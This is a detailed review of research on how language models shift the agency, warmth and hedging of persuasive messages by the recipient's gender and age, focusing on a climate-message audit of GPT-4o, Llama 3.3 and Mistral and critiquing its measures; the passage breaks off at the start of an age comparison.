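# How language models change the agency, warmth and certainty of persuasive text by the recipient's gender and age

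## What is varied and what is measured

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT, write persuasive text such as fundraising appeals, campaign messages and emails asking a boss for a raise. The prompt often mentions who will read the text. Researchers have begun to test whether including the reader's gender or age changes how forceful, warm or certain the wording is. Most of this work concerns gender, and there is much less on age.

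Pauli, Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text*, give an example from Meta's Llama 3.3. They asked it for a persuasive message inviting a sibling to learn a new language, once for a "male sibling" and once for a "female sibling". The message to the brother opens with "Hey bro" and calls a new language "a game-changer for our careers and travel experiences". It treats the project as a challenge and promises a new skill and a partner to practise with. The message to the sister begins "I'd love for you to join me", looks forward to "quality time together" and ends by mentioning an exciting journey. Much else is the same, including the mention of new cultures and the promise that study will be "more fun and motivating with a study buddy".

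The word that changed, "male" or "female", is a conditioning signal, a fact in the prompt that the model can use when it writes. Each output is a targeted message, a persuasive text for a stated recipient or audience. One pair of messages is weak evidence that the word made the difference, because language models choose their words partly at random and Llama might well have written two different messages from the same prompt. Only a tendency across many pairs can show that it did. The full study by Pauli and colleagues covers thirteen models, one of them in sixteen languages.

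### Agency and warmth

Pauli and colleagues describe the brother's message as more agentic and the sister's as more communal. Both terms go back to the psychologist David Bakan. Cuddy, Fiske and Glick (2008) summarise his distinction in *Warmth and Competence as Universal Dimensions of Social Perception*: agency concerns a living being's existence as an individual, and communion its belonging to a larger whole. Andrea Abele and Bogdan Wojciszke later built a model of social judgment on the two concepts. Their paper *Agency and Communion From the Perspective of Self Versus Others* traces agency to a striving to stand apart and expand the self, and communion to a striving to join a larger social unit by caring for others. The qualities of agency include efficiency, competence and assertiveness, while those of communion include benevolence, cooperativeness and empathy. In a text, agency appears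 as language about goals, competence, independence and control, and communion, or warmth for short, appears as language about care, relationships and togetherness.

Each dimension has parts, which matter when deciding which words to count. Abele, Hauke and colleagues (2016), in *Facets of the Fundamental Content Dimensions*, split agency into assertiveness and competence, and communion into warmth in a narrow sense and morality. This four-part structure fitted the answers of 1,808 people in six countries. An ambitious person is motivated to reach a goal, while a capable person could reach it but may not care to. The brother's message includes both parts of agency, with a challenge to take on (assertiveness) and a skill to gain (competence). The sister's message is affectionate but doesn't mention fairness or honesty. Yet the instructions that Pauli and colleagues gave their judge model (a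 language model that scores texts by other models) list trustworthiness and morality under "communal". So two studies that report on communal language can be measuring different things.

### Stereotypes of women, men and older people

People stereotype men as agentic and women as warm. Hentschel, Heilman and Peus (2019) explain in *The Multiple Dimensions of Gender Stereotypes* that social role theory traces these stereotypes to the division of labour. Women have done most of the caring at home and held more of the service jobs, while men have held more of the competitive ones, and people infer from these roles what women and men are like.

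Hentschel and colleagues surveyed 628 American raters and found that both men and women still held the stereotype of women as warmer, rating them as more communal than men. The results for agency were mixed. Male raters generally saw women as less agentic than men. Female raters saw women as less assertive, but equally independent and equally competent to lead. Neither group saw a gap in instrumental competence, the ability to get things done. A word list that counts both "assertive" and "competent" as agency therefore combines a trait these raters still associated more with men and one they no longer did.

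The usual stereotype of older people is that they are warm but less competent. Cuddy and colleagues explain this with their stereotype content model, in which people see a group as warm if it does not compete with them and as competent if it has high status. People tend to see older people as neither competitors nor high in status. In an earlier paper, *This Old Stereotype* (Cuddy, Norton and Fiske, 2005), American respondents rated older people 3.78 out of 5 for warmth, against an average of 3.18 across 24 social groups, and 2.63 for competence, against an average of 3.10. Students in Belgium, Costa Rica, Hong Kong, Israel, Japan and South Korea showed the same pattern, with ratings of 3.49 for warmth and 2.53 for competence.

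This predicts the warmth of persuasive messages more clearly than their agency. Competence is only part of agency, which has more to do with taking effective action, and a competent person can have an ability without using it. Some older evidence covers other parts of agency, including a study in which raters saw older people as less ambitious than younger ones.

Age and gender also interact. Vale, Bisconti and Sublett (2020), in *The Modifiability of the Stereotype Content Model*, gave 717 younger adults a story about an older shopper who receives an unnecessary offer of help. At first, participants saw the older woman as warm and the older man as colder. *What do we really know about age-related stereotypes and well-being* contrasts the "grandmother" and "elder statesman" subtypes. A prompt that mentions a 70-year-old man may therefore call up quite different stereotypes from one that mentions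 a 70-year-old woman. Neither of the two main studies of targeted messages analyses the combination of age and gender.

### How people actually write

Stereotypes about a group often conflict with evidence of what its members do. For example, the 2005 paper on the elderly stereotype cites a review of studies in which older employees were at least as competent at their jobs as younger ones.

Park, Yaden and colleagues (2016), in *Women are Warmer but No Less Assertive than Men*, sorted some ten million Facebook messages from over 52,000 users into 1,281 topics and compared how often women and men used each. They measured the gap with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages in standard deviations. The average gap was small, at 0.12, and only five topics reached 0.5, the usual threshold for a moderate difference. In a second sample of 15,827 users, women's language was considerably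 warmer than men's and slightly more assertive.

The warmth result agrees with earlier reviews, but the assertiveness result conflicts with a meta-analysis by Leaper and Ayres, which found more assertive language among men. Different definitions of assertiveness may explain part of the conflict. Leaper and Ayres counted commands, suggestions, criticism and disagreement as assertive. Park and colleagues counted a topic as assertive if assertive people used it often. Their most assertive topics are largely about parties and nights out, so their measure is quite different from how forcefully someone argues.

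Evidence on hedging is also mixed. Earlier studies reviewed by Park and colleagues found that women used "maybe" and "kind of" more than men. However, *Linguistic gender congruity differentially correlates with film and novel ratings* describes a study of American television interviews in which women used more words expressing certainty than men.

Even a well-established difference in how women and men write would not show how they like others to write to them. The messages alone do not show whether a model that writes more warmly to women is copying how women write, how people write to women, or a stereotype with little basis in either.

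### Certainty, and why it is separate

Certainty concerns how firmly a text commits to its claims. "Solar panels will cut your bill" and "solar panels might cut your bill" have the same subject and much the same tone, but the second leaves the writer a way out. A word such as "might" that weakens a claim is a hedge. Islam (2026), in *Who Gets Which Message?*, an audit of climate messages from three models, treats words such as "will", "must" and "definitely" as certainty markers and words such as "might", "could", "can" and "perhaps" as hedges. If a message has *C* certainty markers and *H* hedges, its modal certainty is

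*M* = (*C* − *H*) / (*C* + *H*),

which runs from −1, where every marker is a hedge, to 1, where none is. Four certainty markers and one hedge give 0.6. The measure is crude, partly because "can" often expresses ability and no doubt at all.

The sister's message is warmer and less agentic than the brother's, but it is more certain. If the contraction "'ll" counts as "will", her message has two certainty markers and no hedge, so its modal certainty is 1. The brother's message also has two markers, but the phrase "can be" in its claim that a new language can be a game-changer is a hedge, so its score is 0.33. Three sentences are too few to show how Llama usually writes, but they do show that warmth isn't a reliable sign of doubt.

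Psychologists have found that agency and warmth are similarly independent. In *Stereotype Content at the Intersection of Gender and Sexual Orientation*, raters' scores for the two were almost uncorrelated (−0.05). Cuddy and colleagues note that a person can be "strong and warm or weak and warm". The same is true of messages, so a warmer message is not necessarily less forceful. For example, "I love you, and you must see a doctor this week" is affectionate, certain and a command.

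Stereotypes can still link warmth and competence. In an experiment by Cuddy, Norton and Fiske, 55 students read about George, a retired plumber of 71. Those who read that he had memory problems and needed his wife to find his keys rated him as warmer than did those who read that he remembered for himself. The sample was small and the evidence is modest, but it is a good reason to score warmth and competence separately. A single scale from "soft" to "strong" would build in the stereotype that warmer means less competent.

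Some existing measures mix these dimensions. In Pauli and colleagues' study, the judge model's definition of a polite tone includes "deferential", "hedged" and "respectful". If messages to women score as more polite, they may contain more hedges, or they may be more courteous without any hedges.

### Text to, about and as a person

*Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification* (2020) separates three ways gender can affect a text: through the person it is about, the person it is addressed to, and the person speaking. For example, a reference letter for a woman is about her, while a message asking her to donate is addressed to her. A model writes as a woman when it plays a female character or drafts a post for a woman to publish under her own name. Bias in one of these does not necessarily carry over to the others, and much of the research on gender in generated text concerns the person the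 text is about.

A persuasive message often combines them. The sibling messages are addressed to the sibling but written in the voice of the user, whose gender the prompt doesn't specify. Persuasive messages also tend to flatter, and flattery describes the reader. When Pauli and colleagues had Llama 3.3 ask a friend for a charity donation, the version for a woman praised her "generosity and compassion", while the version for a man began "As someone I respect". A difference in how a model addresses people can therefore include a difference in how it portrays them.

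### Stated and inferred attributes

In both main studies, the prompt states the recipient's attributes outright. Pauli and colleagues insert "female" or "male". Islam names a gender and one of four age bands, from 18–24 to 65 and over. The researcher therefore knows exactly what the model was told, but the method is a little artificial. Few people would write "my male sibling" when they could write "my brother", and the odd phrase may draw more attention to gender than ordinary wording would. Pauli and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test other indicators. Both studies cover only two genders.

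A model could instead infer gender or age from a first name, a mention of grandchildren or the way someone writes. Text often contains enough information to do so. Park and colleagues report that statistical models can classify an author's gender from text with more than 90% accuracy. But those models were built for the task, and a chatbot may not make such inferences unprompted or change its style because of them. Results for stated attributes may therefore not apply to inferred ones. The difference matters in practice because users can leave a stated attribute out of a prompt but may not know what clues the rest of it contains.

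### Why sentiment and toxicity scores miss the difference

Many checks for bias in generated text use sentiment scores, which rate how negative or positive a text is, or toxicity scores, which detect insults, threats and slurs. Neither kind of score is much use on the sibling messages, because both messages are cheerful and neither is rude. Islam argues that persuasion works through agency, certainty and direct calls to action, which these scores don't capture.

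For the climate messages, Islam combined agency, certainty and the number of commands into one index, then compared it with scores from VADER, a common sentiment scorer, on 440 messages from each model. The correlations were −0.05 for GPT-4o, 0.11 for Llama 3.3 and 0.02 for Mistral Large 2.1. Sentiment therefore accounts for at most about 1% of the variation in the index, which suggests that the index measures something else, though not necessarily persuasive force.

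A positive tone can be part of the problem. Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues argued in 2002 that, for groups such as older people, the flattering belief that they are warm and the unflattering belief that they lack competence together help preserve the advantage of more privileged groups. A sentiment score would detect the praise for warmth but miss the belief that the group lacks competence.

Weaker evidence suggests that safeguards against open sexism do not affect this kind of bias. Fang (2025) found in an undergraduate research report, *A Future Only “Generated” for Some*, that most of the models tested rejected openly sexist statements, yet 57% of 750 stories from five models contained the stereotype under test. Other AI models scored the stories, and Fang based the prompts on stereotypes found in earlier stories, so the 57% does not measure how common those stereotypes are in general.

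### Kinds of evidence

Word counts like Islam's can show whether the vocabulary of messages differs by recipient, but a reader might never notice the difference. Pauli and colleagues compare messages side by side, using a judge model and, for Llama 3.3, human annotators. This method also picks up phrasing that no word list contains, but its results depend on what the scorer takes warmth or directness to be. Audits of reference letters, biographies and stories show which traits models give to the women and men they write about, which is only indirect evidence of how models would address them. Researchers need trials with readers to learn whether tailoring changes what readers believe or do, and neither of the two main studies included one. To find out why a model shifts its style, and what would stop it, researchers need experiments that alter the prompt, the training or the model's internal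 workings.

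## Word-count evidence on gender: climate messages from three models

Islam had GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large 2.1 write short climate messages for men and for women, and counted words in the results. In all three models, the messages for women scored lower on modal certainty. The gap is small, and the word "can", which Islam counted as a hedge, may account for much of it. Agency was clearly higher for men only in GPT-4o's messages, but that result is fragile, and the evidence on warmth is even weaker.

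### The prompts

Every prompt begins by defining two positions. "Pro-energy" means supporting oil, gas, coal and fracking, and "clean-energy" means supporting renewable energy. The model must then write a 50-word message encouraging a group such as "Young Adult (18-24), Female" to adopt one of these positions.

Islam used two sets of prompts. The minimal prompts gave only a gender, one of four age bands and a position (pro-energy or clean energy), so each model wrote 16 messages, eight for each gender. The context-rich prompts added one of five US regions and a theme, such as patriotism or human health. There were five pro-energy themes and six clean-energy themes, so each model wrote 2 × 4 × 5 × 11 = 440 messages, 220 for each gender.

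Every prompt for a woman has a matching prompt for a man with the same age, region, theme and position, so none of these can explain an average difference between the genders. But no prompt left out the recipient's gender, so if messages for women contain more hedges, the study cannot show whether the models added hedges for women or removed them for men.

The prompts were also a little confusing. Despite the definition, Llama sometimes treated "pro-energy" as meaning personal vigour, and one of its messages to women over 65 listed "mobility and reduced fatigue" among the benefits. All three models date from 2024, so the results may not hold for the stronger models that have since replaced them.

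Much of the method comes from research on reference letters. *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model* (Wan, Pu and colleagues, 2023) compared minimal prompts with richer ones, using the same nine word categories and a similar test of formality. Some of the word lists are better suited to letters about a person than to climate messages addressed to one.

### Odds ratios from the minimal prompts

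For the minimal prompts, Islam analysed only vocabulary, using the nine word lists. The measure was the odds ratio. Suppose the men's messages contain *T*ₘ words from all the lists together, of which *E*ₘ belong to the category of interest, and the women's messages contain *T*f and *E*f. Then

OR = [(*E*ₘ + 1) / (*T*ₘ − *E*ₘ + 1)] ÷ [(*E*f + 1) / (*T*f − *E*f + 1)].

The added ones prevent division by zero. The category is more prominent in messages for men if the result is above 1, and in messages for women if it is below 1.

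The paper illustrates the formula with invented counts, in which "driven" makes up 25 of 500 adjectives in messages for men and 10 of 600 in messages for women. The odds ratio is (26/476) ÷ (11/591), or about 2.93. The paper gives 2.47, which is an arithmetic mistake, but an error in this example does not show that the actual results are wrong.

The odds ratios for the nine categories were as follows.

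| Category | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 | Mistral Large 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine | 2.01 | 1.39 | 1.14 |
| Agentic | 4.03 | 1.44 | 4.20 |
| Standout | 1.14 | 1.36 | 1.12 |
| Leadership | 1.70 | 1.39 | 1.14 |
| Ability | 0.33 | 2.66 | 1.14 |
| Professional | 1.15 | 0.43 | 3.58 |
| Communal | 1.14 | 0.43 | 1.12 |
| Personal | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Feminine | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.44 |

Five word categories fit the stereotypes in all three models. Masculine, agentic, leadership and standout words (praise such as "remarkable") are more common in messages to men, although several of the ratios are barely above 1. Personal words, such as "home", "family" and "child", are more common in messages to women. Other categories vary by model. Ability words are more common for women in GPT-4o and for men in Llama, while professional words are more common for women in Llama and for men in Mistral. Communal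 words, the most direct measure of warmth here, are more common for women only in Llama.

These figures come from very little text. Eight messages of 50 words total about 400 words, few of which are on any list. If each gender's messages contained 25 listed words, including three agentic words for men and none for women, the odds ratio would be about 4.5. With only two for men, it would be 3.25. An odds ratio of 4 may therefore come from a difference of only two or three words. Mistral's identical scores of 1.14 for three different categories also suggest tiny counts. Islam acknowledges that the sample is too small for stable results and treats this part of the study as a diagnostic baseline.

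Another problem with the lists is that words that describe a person's character in a reference letter can mean something else in a message about energy. The agentic list Islam prints includes every word beginning with "independen", but "energy independence" is a stock phrase in arguments for oil and gas, and both GPT-4o and Llama used it in a sample message for older men. The feminine list includes words beginning with "support", although half the prompts are about supporting fossil fuels. It also includes words beginning with "empower", so "Empower your future", which GPT-4o used to open a message to a young woman, counts as feminine language even though it is about gaining power.

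The masculine list includes "guy", "man" and "dude", and the feminine list includes "lady", "woman" and "girl". A message that greets its readers as "ladies" will therefore score as more feminine regardless of its other content. Some of the difference in these two categories arises only because the model addressed the audience named in the prompt.

### Nouns and adjectives in the larger set

The 440 context-rich messages per model are a better sample. Islam listed the ten nouns and ten adjectives that leaned most strongly towards each gender. Llama's nouns are mostly forms of address. Seven of the ten for men are words for a man, including "gentleman", "dude" and "bro", and six of the ten for women are words for a woman, including "sister", "belle" and "lady". Half of Mistral's nouns for men are also words for a man.

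GPT-4o's nouns are more informative, because hardly any of them refer to the reader's gender. Those for men include "market", "trailblazer", "adventure", "innovator" and "success", while those for women include "comfort", "tradition", "home" and "voice". This looks like the familiar contrast between agency and warmth, although "grandkid", which is on the men's list, doesn't fit it.

The adjectives are more mixed. GPT-4o's list for women includes "warm", "dear" and "beloved", though "warm" may describe a heated house in a message about energy. Llama's list for women includes "friendly" and "beautiful", but also "independent" and "empowered", which fit the stereotype of men better.

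Any two sets of messages would produce lists like these, even if they differed only by chance. Some entries look like the result of chance, such as "southwest" among GPT-4o's adjectives for women and "midwest" among Llama's for men, because every region occurred equally often in the prompts for each gender. The paper does not give counts for individual words, so readers cannot tell which differences are reliable.

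Islam summarised the lists with the Word Embedding Association Test, which represents words as points in a space where words with similar uses lie close together. A positive score means that the women's words are closer to terms for family or support, and the men's words closer to terms for career or power. All twelve scores were positive, ranging from 0.004 to 0.218 for career and family and from 0.020 to 0.079 for power and support.

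The paper gives no significance tests for these scores, and two of them are almost zero. The test is also partly circular, because "mother" is both on Llama's list of nouns for women and one of the family terms. "Sister" is close to those terms too, so a model that merely greets women as sisters would get a positive score.

### How the Persuasion Bias Index works

Islam built the Persuasion Bias Index (PBI) to measure how forcefully a message tries to persuade. It has three parts. The first is agency. If a message has *P* high-agency verbs and *L* low-agency verbs, its agency score is

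*A* = (*P* − *L*) / (*P* + *L*).

The second is modal certainty, *M*, the balance of certainty markers and hedges. The third is the number of imperatives, or commands, *I*, such as "Join us" or "Call your reps". The index is

PBI = *A* + *M* + 0.1 × *I*.

Agency and modal certainty both run from −1 to 1. The number of commands has no upper limit, and the factor of 0.1 keeps it from dominating the total.

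Two messages to women over 65 show how the scoring works. GPT-4o's message promises cleaner air and better health, says "we can ensure a sustainable world" and ends with "Join us today!" It scores −1 for agency because "means", in "Renewable energy means cleaner air", counts as a low-agency verb, and −1 for modal certainty because of the word "can". Its two commands add 0.2, for a total of −1.8. Mistral's message tells the reader to save money and ask about solar power, and promises "Your grandkids and wallet will thank you." It scores 1 for agency, 1 for modal certainty and 0.3 for its three commands, for a total of 2.3.

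The two messages therefore score more than four points apart, while the average gender gap on the same scale is at most 0.23. Single words have a large effect on the score of a short text. The first message hardly reads as hesitant, and the certainty in the second comes from a joke about a grateful wallet.

### The results for gender

Islam calculated the index only for the context-rich messages. The results below give the average for each gender. The *t*-value is the gap between the two averages divided by its standard error, and a negative value means a higher score for men. The *p*-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if gender made no difference. The rows for commands give the number per message before scaling.

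| Model | Measure | Women | Men | *t* | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Agency | 0.423 | 0.600 | −2.02 | 0.044 |
| | Modal certainty | −0.186 | −0.064 | −3.65 | 0.0003 |
| | Commands | 2.346 | 2.196 | 1.69 | 0.092 |
| | PBI | 0.335 | 0.562 | −3.15 | 0.002 |
| Llama 3.3 | Agency | 0.656 | 0.500 | 0.83 | 0.410 |
| | Modal certainty | −0.318 | −0.177 | −3.04 | 0.003 |
| | Commands | 2.168 | 2.100 | 0.82 | 0.415 |
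| | PBI | −0.006 | 0.119 | −2.12 | 0.034 |
| Mistral Large 2.1 | Agency | 0.336 | 0.298 | 0.33 | 0.741 |
| | Modal certainty | −0.259 | −0.136 | −2.94 | 0.004 |
| | Commands | 2.305 | 2.105 | 2.13 | 0.033 |
| | PBI | 0.165 | 0.229 | −0.83 | 0.409 |

Modal certainty is the only measure that differs significantly by gender in all three models, and it is higher in messages for men. The score is negative for both genders, so hedges outweigh certainty markers even in messages for men. Agency differs significantly only in GPT-4o. In Llama and Mistral, average agency is slightly higher for women, but these gaps could easily be due to chance.

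Women received slightly more commands than men in every model, and the difference was significant in Mistral. This does not fit the simple idea that models push men and coax women. *Connotation Frames of Power and Agency in Modern Films* (Sap, Prasetio and colleagues, 2017) found the reverse pattern in film dialogue, where men used more imperatives and women more hedges, but that result concerns how characters speak, not how others speak to them.

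With twelve tests, one or two might well pass the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance. A common correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.004. The three results for modal certainty still pass, and so does GPT-4o's overall index. GPT-4o's difference in agency, Mistral's difference in commands and Llama's overall index do not.

### The size of the certainty gap

The gender differences are statistically significant but small. With 220 messages for each gender, multiplying the *t*-value by √(2/220) gives a Cohen's *d* of 0.35 for GPT-4o, 0.29 for Llama and 0.28 for Mistral, all well below the 0.5 that marks a moderate difference.

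Each average is a whole number divided by 220. GPT-4o's, for example, are −41/220 for women and −14/220 for men. This would be unlikely unless almost every message scored exactly −1, 0 or 1. A 50-word message rarely contains more than one or two markers, and a single hedge with no certainty marker is enough for the lowest possible score.

On this reading, hedged messages outnumbered certain ones by 41 for women and 14 for men in GPT-4o, by 70 and 39 in Llama, and by 57 and 30 in Mistral. The difference between the genders is 27 to 31 messages out of 220, roughly as if one woman in seven or eight received a hedged message where a man would have received an unhedged one.

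If the scores were indeed −1, 0 or 1, the *t*-values show that about 14% of GPT-4o's messages, 30% of Llama's and 23% of Mistral's scored something other than zero. Nearly all of these must have scored −1, because otherwise the averages would be closer to zero. Words such as "will" and "must" therefore seldom outnumbered hedges in messages to either gender. The models did not write to men with striking certainty, but they used words from the list of hedges more often when writing to women.

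### The problem with "can"

Counting "can" as a hedge is doubtful because the word often states an ability, as in "she can swim". Two studies measured how often it does so in labelled sentences.

Owan, Gini and Kang (2022), in *Quirk or Palmer*, asked crowd workers to label modal verbs in everyday English conversations. Where a majority agreed on a label, "can" meant ability in 657 of 780 cases (84%) and possibility in 96 (12%). "Might" meant possibility in 324 of 347 cases (93%). "Could", also on the list of hedges, meant ability more often (302 of 445 cases) than possibility (119).

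Written English gives a similar result for "can". In the data used in *Multilingual Modal Sense Classification using a Convolutional Neural Network* (Marasović and Frank, 2016), "can" expressed likelihood in 2 of 388 uses in one collection of texts and 88 of 870 in another, which covered 19 genres. Most of the other uses expressed ability. None of these collections consists of persuasive messages, where the proportions may differ, but all suggest that "can" is usually not a hedge.

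Islam prints excerpts from ten messages with a modal certainty of −1, and in all ten the hedge is "can". One of Mistral's messages to women says "Together, we can power our homes and careers", and one to men says "Your experience can power this change". Both score as completely uncertain, though most readers would probably take them as encouragement. Telling people what they are able to do is arguably agentic, since competence is part of agency, so these messages may be losing points on the index for a quality that should raise their score.

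Some uses of "can" do weaken a claim. "Clean energy can boost your health", from a message to older men, is a weaker claim than "clean energy will boost your health". Removing "can" from the list would miss these cases. Sorting the uses by meaning would be better, but this is difficult even for people. In a study by Owan and colleagues, annotators choosing among eight senses of a modal verb agreed only 58% of the time.

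The printed examples suggest another explanation for the gap in certainty. "Together, we can" is a common campaign phrase that stresses joint effort, but its "can" is counted as a hedge. If models use the phrase more often when writing to women, the difference in certainty would partly be a difference in warmth. This is only a hypothesis, because the examples include the phrase in messages to both genders and Islam does not report separate counts for each hedge. Recounting the messages without "can", or with only the uses that express doubt, would show how much of the gap remains.

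### The problem with the agency score

The agency score has a weaker basis than the score for modal certainty. Its verbs come from the lexicon that Sap and colleagues made for their study of films. Crowd workers labelled 2,000 verbs by reading phrases with placeholders, such as "X rescued Y", and judging how powerful and decisive the verb made its subject seem. Their agreement was low, at 0.27 on a scale where 1 is perfect, though they rarely gave the same verb opposite labels.

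The labels describe the grammatical subject of the verb. In a film script this is often a character, and Sap and colleagues used software to find the verbs whose subjects were characters. In a climate message the subject may be the reader, solar power or the writer's side of the debate. In "Renewable energy means cleaner air", the low-agency label on "means" applies to renewable energy, not to the older woman reading the message.

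About 78% of the lexicon's verbs imply high agency and 11% imply low agency, so a text that used all of them equally often would score about 0.76. A positive average is therefore not evidence that a message is especially empowering, and only differences between groups are informative.

The software also seems to have mistaken some nouns for verbs. In the examples Islam prints to explain the index, the words highlighted as high-agency verbs include "waves", "trips" and "storms", which are plural nouns in their sentences. "Fishing trips" thus appears to have raised the agency score of a message to an older man.

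A larger problem is that many messages contained no verb from either group, so their agency score would be zero divided by zero. According to the sample sizes in Islam's comparison of agency with sentiment scores, agency could be calculated for 298 of GPT-4o's 440 messages, 241 of Mistral's and 70 of Llama's. Llama's averages of 0.66 for women and 0.50 for men therefore cover only about one in six of its messages.

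The paper does not explain how its overall index treats the unscored messages, but its figures make clear that they counted as zero. If GPT-4o's 298 scored messages were split evenly, 149 for each gender, and the remaining 71 for each gender counted as zero, women's average agency falls from 0.423 to 0.423 × 149/220 = 0.286. Adding modal certainty and a tenth of the commands gives 0.286 − 0.186 + 0.235 = 0.335, exactly the printed score. The same calculation for men gives 0.406 − 0.064 + 0.220 = 0.562, which also matches. Adding the printed averages without this adjustment would give 0.471 and 0.756.

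The scores for the other two models fit the same rule, with 32 scored messages for women and 38 for men in Llama, and 127 for women and 114 for men in Mistral. Under this rule, a message with no listed verb gets the same score as one with equal numbers of high- and low-agency verbs. This applies to 370 of the 440 Llama messages.

### What makes up the overall gap

With missing scores counted as zero, the gap in the index splits exactly into its three parts. The figures below are the men's average minus the women's, so a positive number means a higher score for men. Some rows do not quite add up because of rounding.

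| Model | Agency | Modal certainty | Commands (× 0.1) | Total gap in PBI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.120 | 0.123 | −0.015 | 0.228 |
| Llama 3.3 | −0.009 | 0.141 | −0.007 | 0.125 |
| Mistral Large 2.1 | −0.039 | 0.123 | −0.020 | 0.063 |

In GPT-4o, agency and modal certainty contribute about equally to the gender gap in the overall score. In Llama and Mistral, modal certainty accounts for more than the whole gap, and the other two parts slightly reduce it. The certainty gap is almost the same size in GPT-4o and Mistral, so their overall scores differ mainly because agency widens the gap in GPT-4o and narrows it in Mistral.

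This makes the index a poor summary. GPT-4o and Mistral both used more hedges for women and gave them slightly more commands, but a reader who saw only the totals might conclude that GPT-4o favours men on every aspect of persuasion and that Mistral hardly distinguishes between the genders.

The result also depends on how much weight the index gives each command. Islam chose the factor of 0.1 to keep the parts in balance, which is reasonable because a typical message contains two commands. But if each command counted as a full point, Mistral's index would be about 0.12 higher for women. The index would still be higher for men in GPT-4o and Llama, but the gaps would shrink to about 0.09 and 0.06. No data on readers' reactions support one weight over another.

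For the same reason, the index cannot show which messages are more persuasive. Islam calls a higher score a "persuasive framing advantage" in slides for a conference talk, but the paper acknowledges that the study did not measure changes in belief or behaviour. Readers may resent commands and exaggerated certainty, so a higher score could be a disadvantage.

### Warmth, emotion and formality

The index does not measure warmth. The minimal prompts provide some evidence about it, since personal words tended to be more common in messages to women in all three models, but communal words did so only in Llama. For the context-rich messages, Islam used an emotion classifier, a program that estimates how strongly a text expresses each of 27 emotions or no emotion.

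The clearest result is from Llama, whose messages on the theme of future generations had an average "caring" score of 0.31 for women and 0.15 for men. On support for climate policy, the scores were 0.18 and 0.09. Both gaps are large relative to the variation between messages (Cohen's *d* of about 0.8 and 1.1), but each comparison includes only 20 messages per gender, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

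GPT-4o showed a different pattern, with more "approval" in messages to men on both themes (0.39 vs. 0.31 and 0.46 vs. 0.37). Its messages to women expressed more "desire" and "gratitude", and more "optimism" on climate policy. Neither GPT-4o nor Mistral had a significant difference in "caring", so the evidence that models write more caringly to women comes from one of the three models.

For gender, this analysis covered only two of the eleven themes, both arguments for clean energy. The 28 categories, two themes and three models gave 168 possible comparisons. Islam reports 25 with a *p*-value below 0.05, while chance alone would produce about eight. Some of the differences are probably real, but it is hard to tell which.

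Several of the differences are also too small to matter. The strongest statistical result for any emotion is that Llama expressed more "nervousness" to women, but the average scores were 0.0012 for women and 0.0008 for men. The differences in "sadness" and "grief" are similarly tiny. Islam interprets such results as a tendency to present women as more emotional, but a reader would be unlikely to notice a difference in wording that changes a classifier's score by less than a thousandth.

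Formality is less directly related to warmth. A second classifier rated Llama's messages to women as more formal than its messages to men (*t* = −3.23, *p* = 0.001), a gap of about 0.3 standard deviations. GPT-4o's and Mistral's messages differed in the same direction, but not significantly. Llama's frequent use of "bro" and "dude" may explain much of the gap, since these greetings make a text informal and have few equivalents for women.

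Greater formality could suggest respect or distance, and the classifier cannot distinguish the two. Wan and colleagues treated formality as a sign of professionalism and found that letters about men were more formal. In the climate messages, at least for Llama, those addressed to women were more formal. A model may well describe men formally but address them casually, so findings from letters about people do not reliably apply to messages addressed to them.

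### Does context make the differences larger?

According to the paper's abstract, adding a theme and a region will "systematically amplify these disparities". This would matter because real campaigns usually give a model more context than a gender and an age. To test it, one would apply the same measure to messages from prompts with and without these details and compare the gaps.

Islam does not compare the minimal and context-rich prompts on the same measure. The odds ratios for the nine word categories cover only the minimal prompts, while the index, emotion scores, formality scores and word association test cover only the context-rich ones. The paper explains that 16 messages per model were too few to analyse style or persuasion. This was sensible, but it leaves no baseline for measuring whether context increases bias. Islam's slides confirm the restriction but still describe the richer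 prompts as a measure of "context-amplified bias", though their closing summary makes the more modest claim that these prompts allow "stronger audits".

The larger sample can also make gender differences seem amplified. A small difference can be statistically significant with 220 messages for each gender, while even a fairly large one usually is not with eight. More significant results in the larger set therefore do not show that the differences grew.

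Context could have either effect. A theme such as future generations might encourage a model to write to women as mothers. But the model also has to fit the theme and region into 50 words, which could leave less room for stereotypes about the reader. Applying the nine word lists to the 440 existing messages as well could partly settle the question. A stronger test would repeat each minimal prompt until both sets were the same size. It could also add the theme and the region separately to show which changes the gap.

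## Word-count evidence on age, and slogans compared with an untargeted version

Islam also varied the reader's age, having each model write 110 context-rich messages for each of four age bands (18–24, 25–44, 45–64, and 65 and over). The age band that received the most forceful messages differed between models, but it was never the youngest. All three models wrote less formally to young adults, and they used more words about innovation for younger readers and more about tradition for older ones. Researchers have studied age far less than gender, and a second word-count study that covers age, on slogans for savings products, has serious errors in its figures.

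### Forcefulness at four ages

The averages for each age band are below. Islam prints the total number of commands, and dividing by 110 gives the number per message.

| Model | Age | Agency | Modal certainty | Commands | PBI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18–24 | 0.528 | −0.136 | 2.49 | 0.429 |
| | 25–44 | 0.460 | −0.082 | 2.36 | 0.455 |
| | 45–64 | 0.567 | −0.082 | 2.05 | 0.572 |
| | 65+ | 0.482 | −0.200 | 2.17 | 0.337 |
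| Llama 3.3 | 18–24 | 0.455 | −0.264 | 2.37 | 0.019 |
| | 25–44 | 0.750 | −0.264 | 2.17 | 0.035 |
| | 45–64 | 0.857 | −0.227 | 2.03 | 0.139 |
| | 65+ | 0.308 | −0.236 | 1.96 | 0.033 |
| Mistral Large 2.1 | 18–24 | 0.388 | −0.155 | 1.87 | 0.248 |
| | 25–44 | 0.050 | −0.127 | 2.22 | 0.122 |
| | 45–64 | 0.244 | −0.264 | 2.31 | 0.101 |
| | 65+ | 0.589 | −0.245 | 2.42 | 0.318 |

The overall index (PBI) peaks at 45–64 in GPT-4o and Llama and at 65 and over in Mistral. In Llama, it is lowest at 18–24. The number of commands also follows no common pattern across the models, falling with each older age group in Llama and rising with each in Mistral.

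Llama's agency averages again come from very few scored messages. Working back from the index, as was done for gender, gives 11, 12, 21 and 26 for the four age bands.

Islam compared only two age bands on these measures, 45–64 and 65 and over. In the results below, a positive gap means a higher score for ages 45–64.

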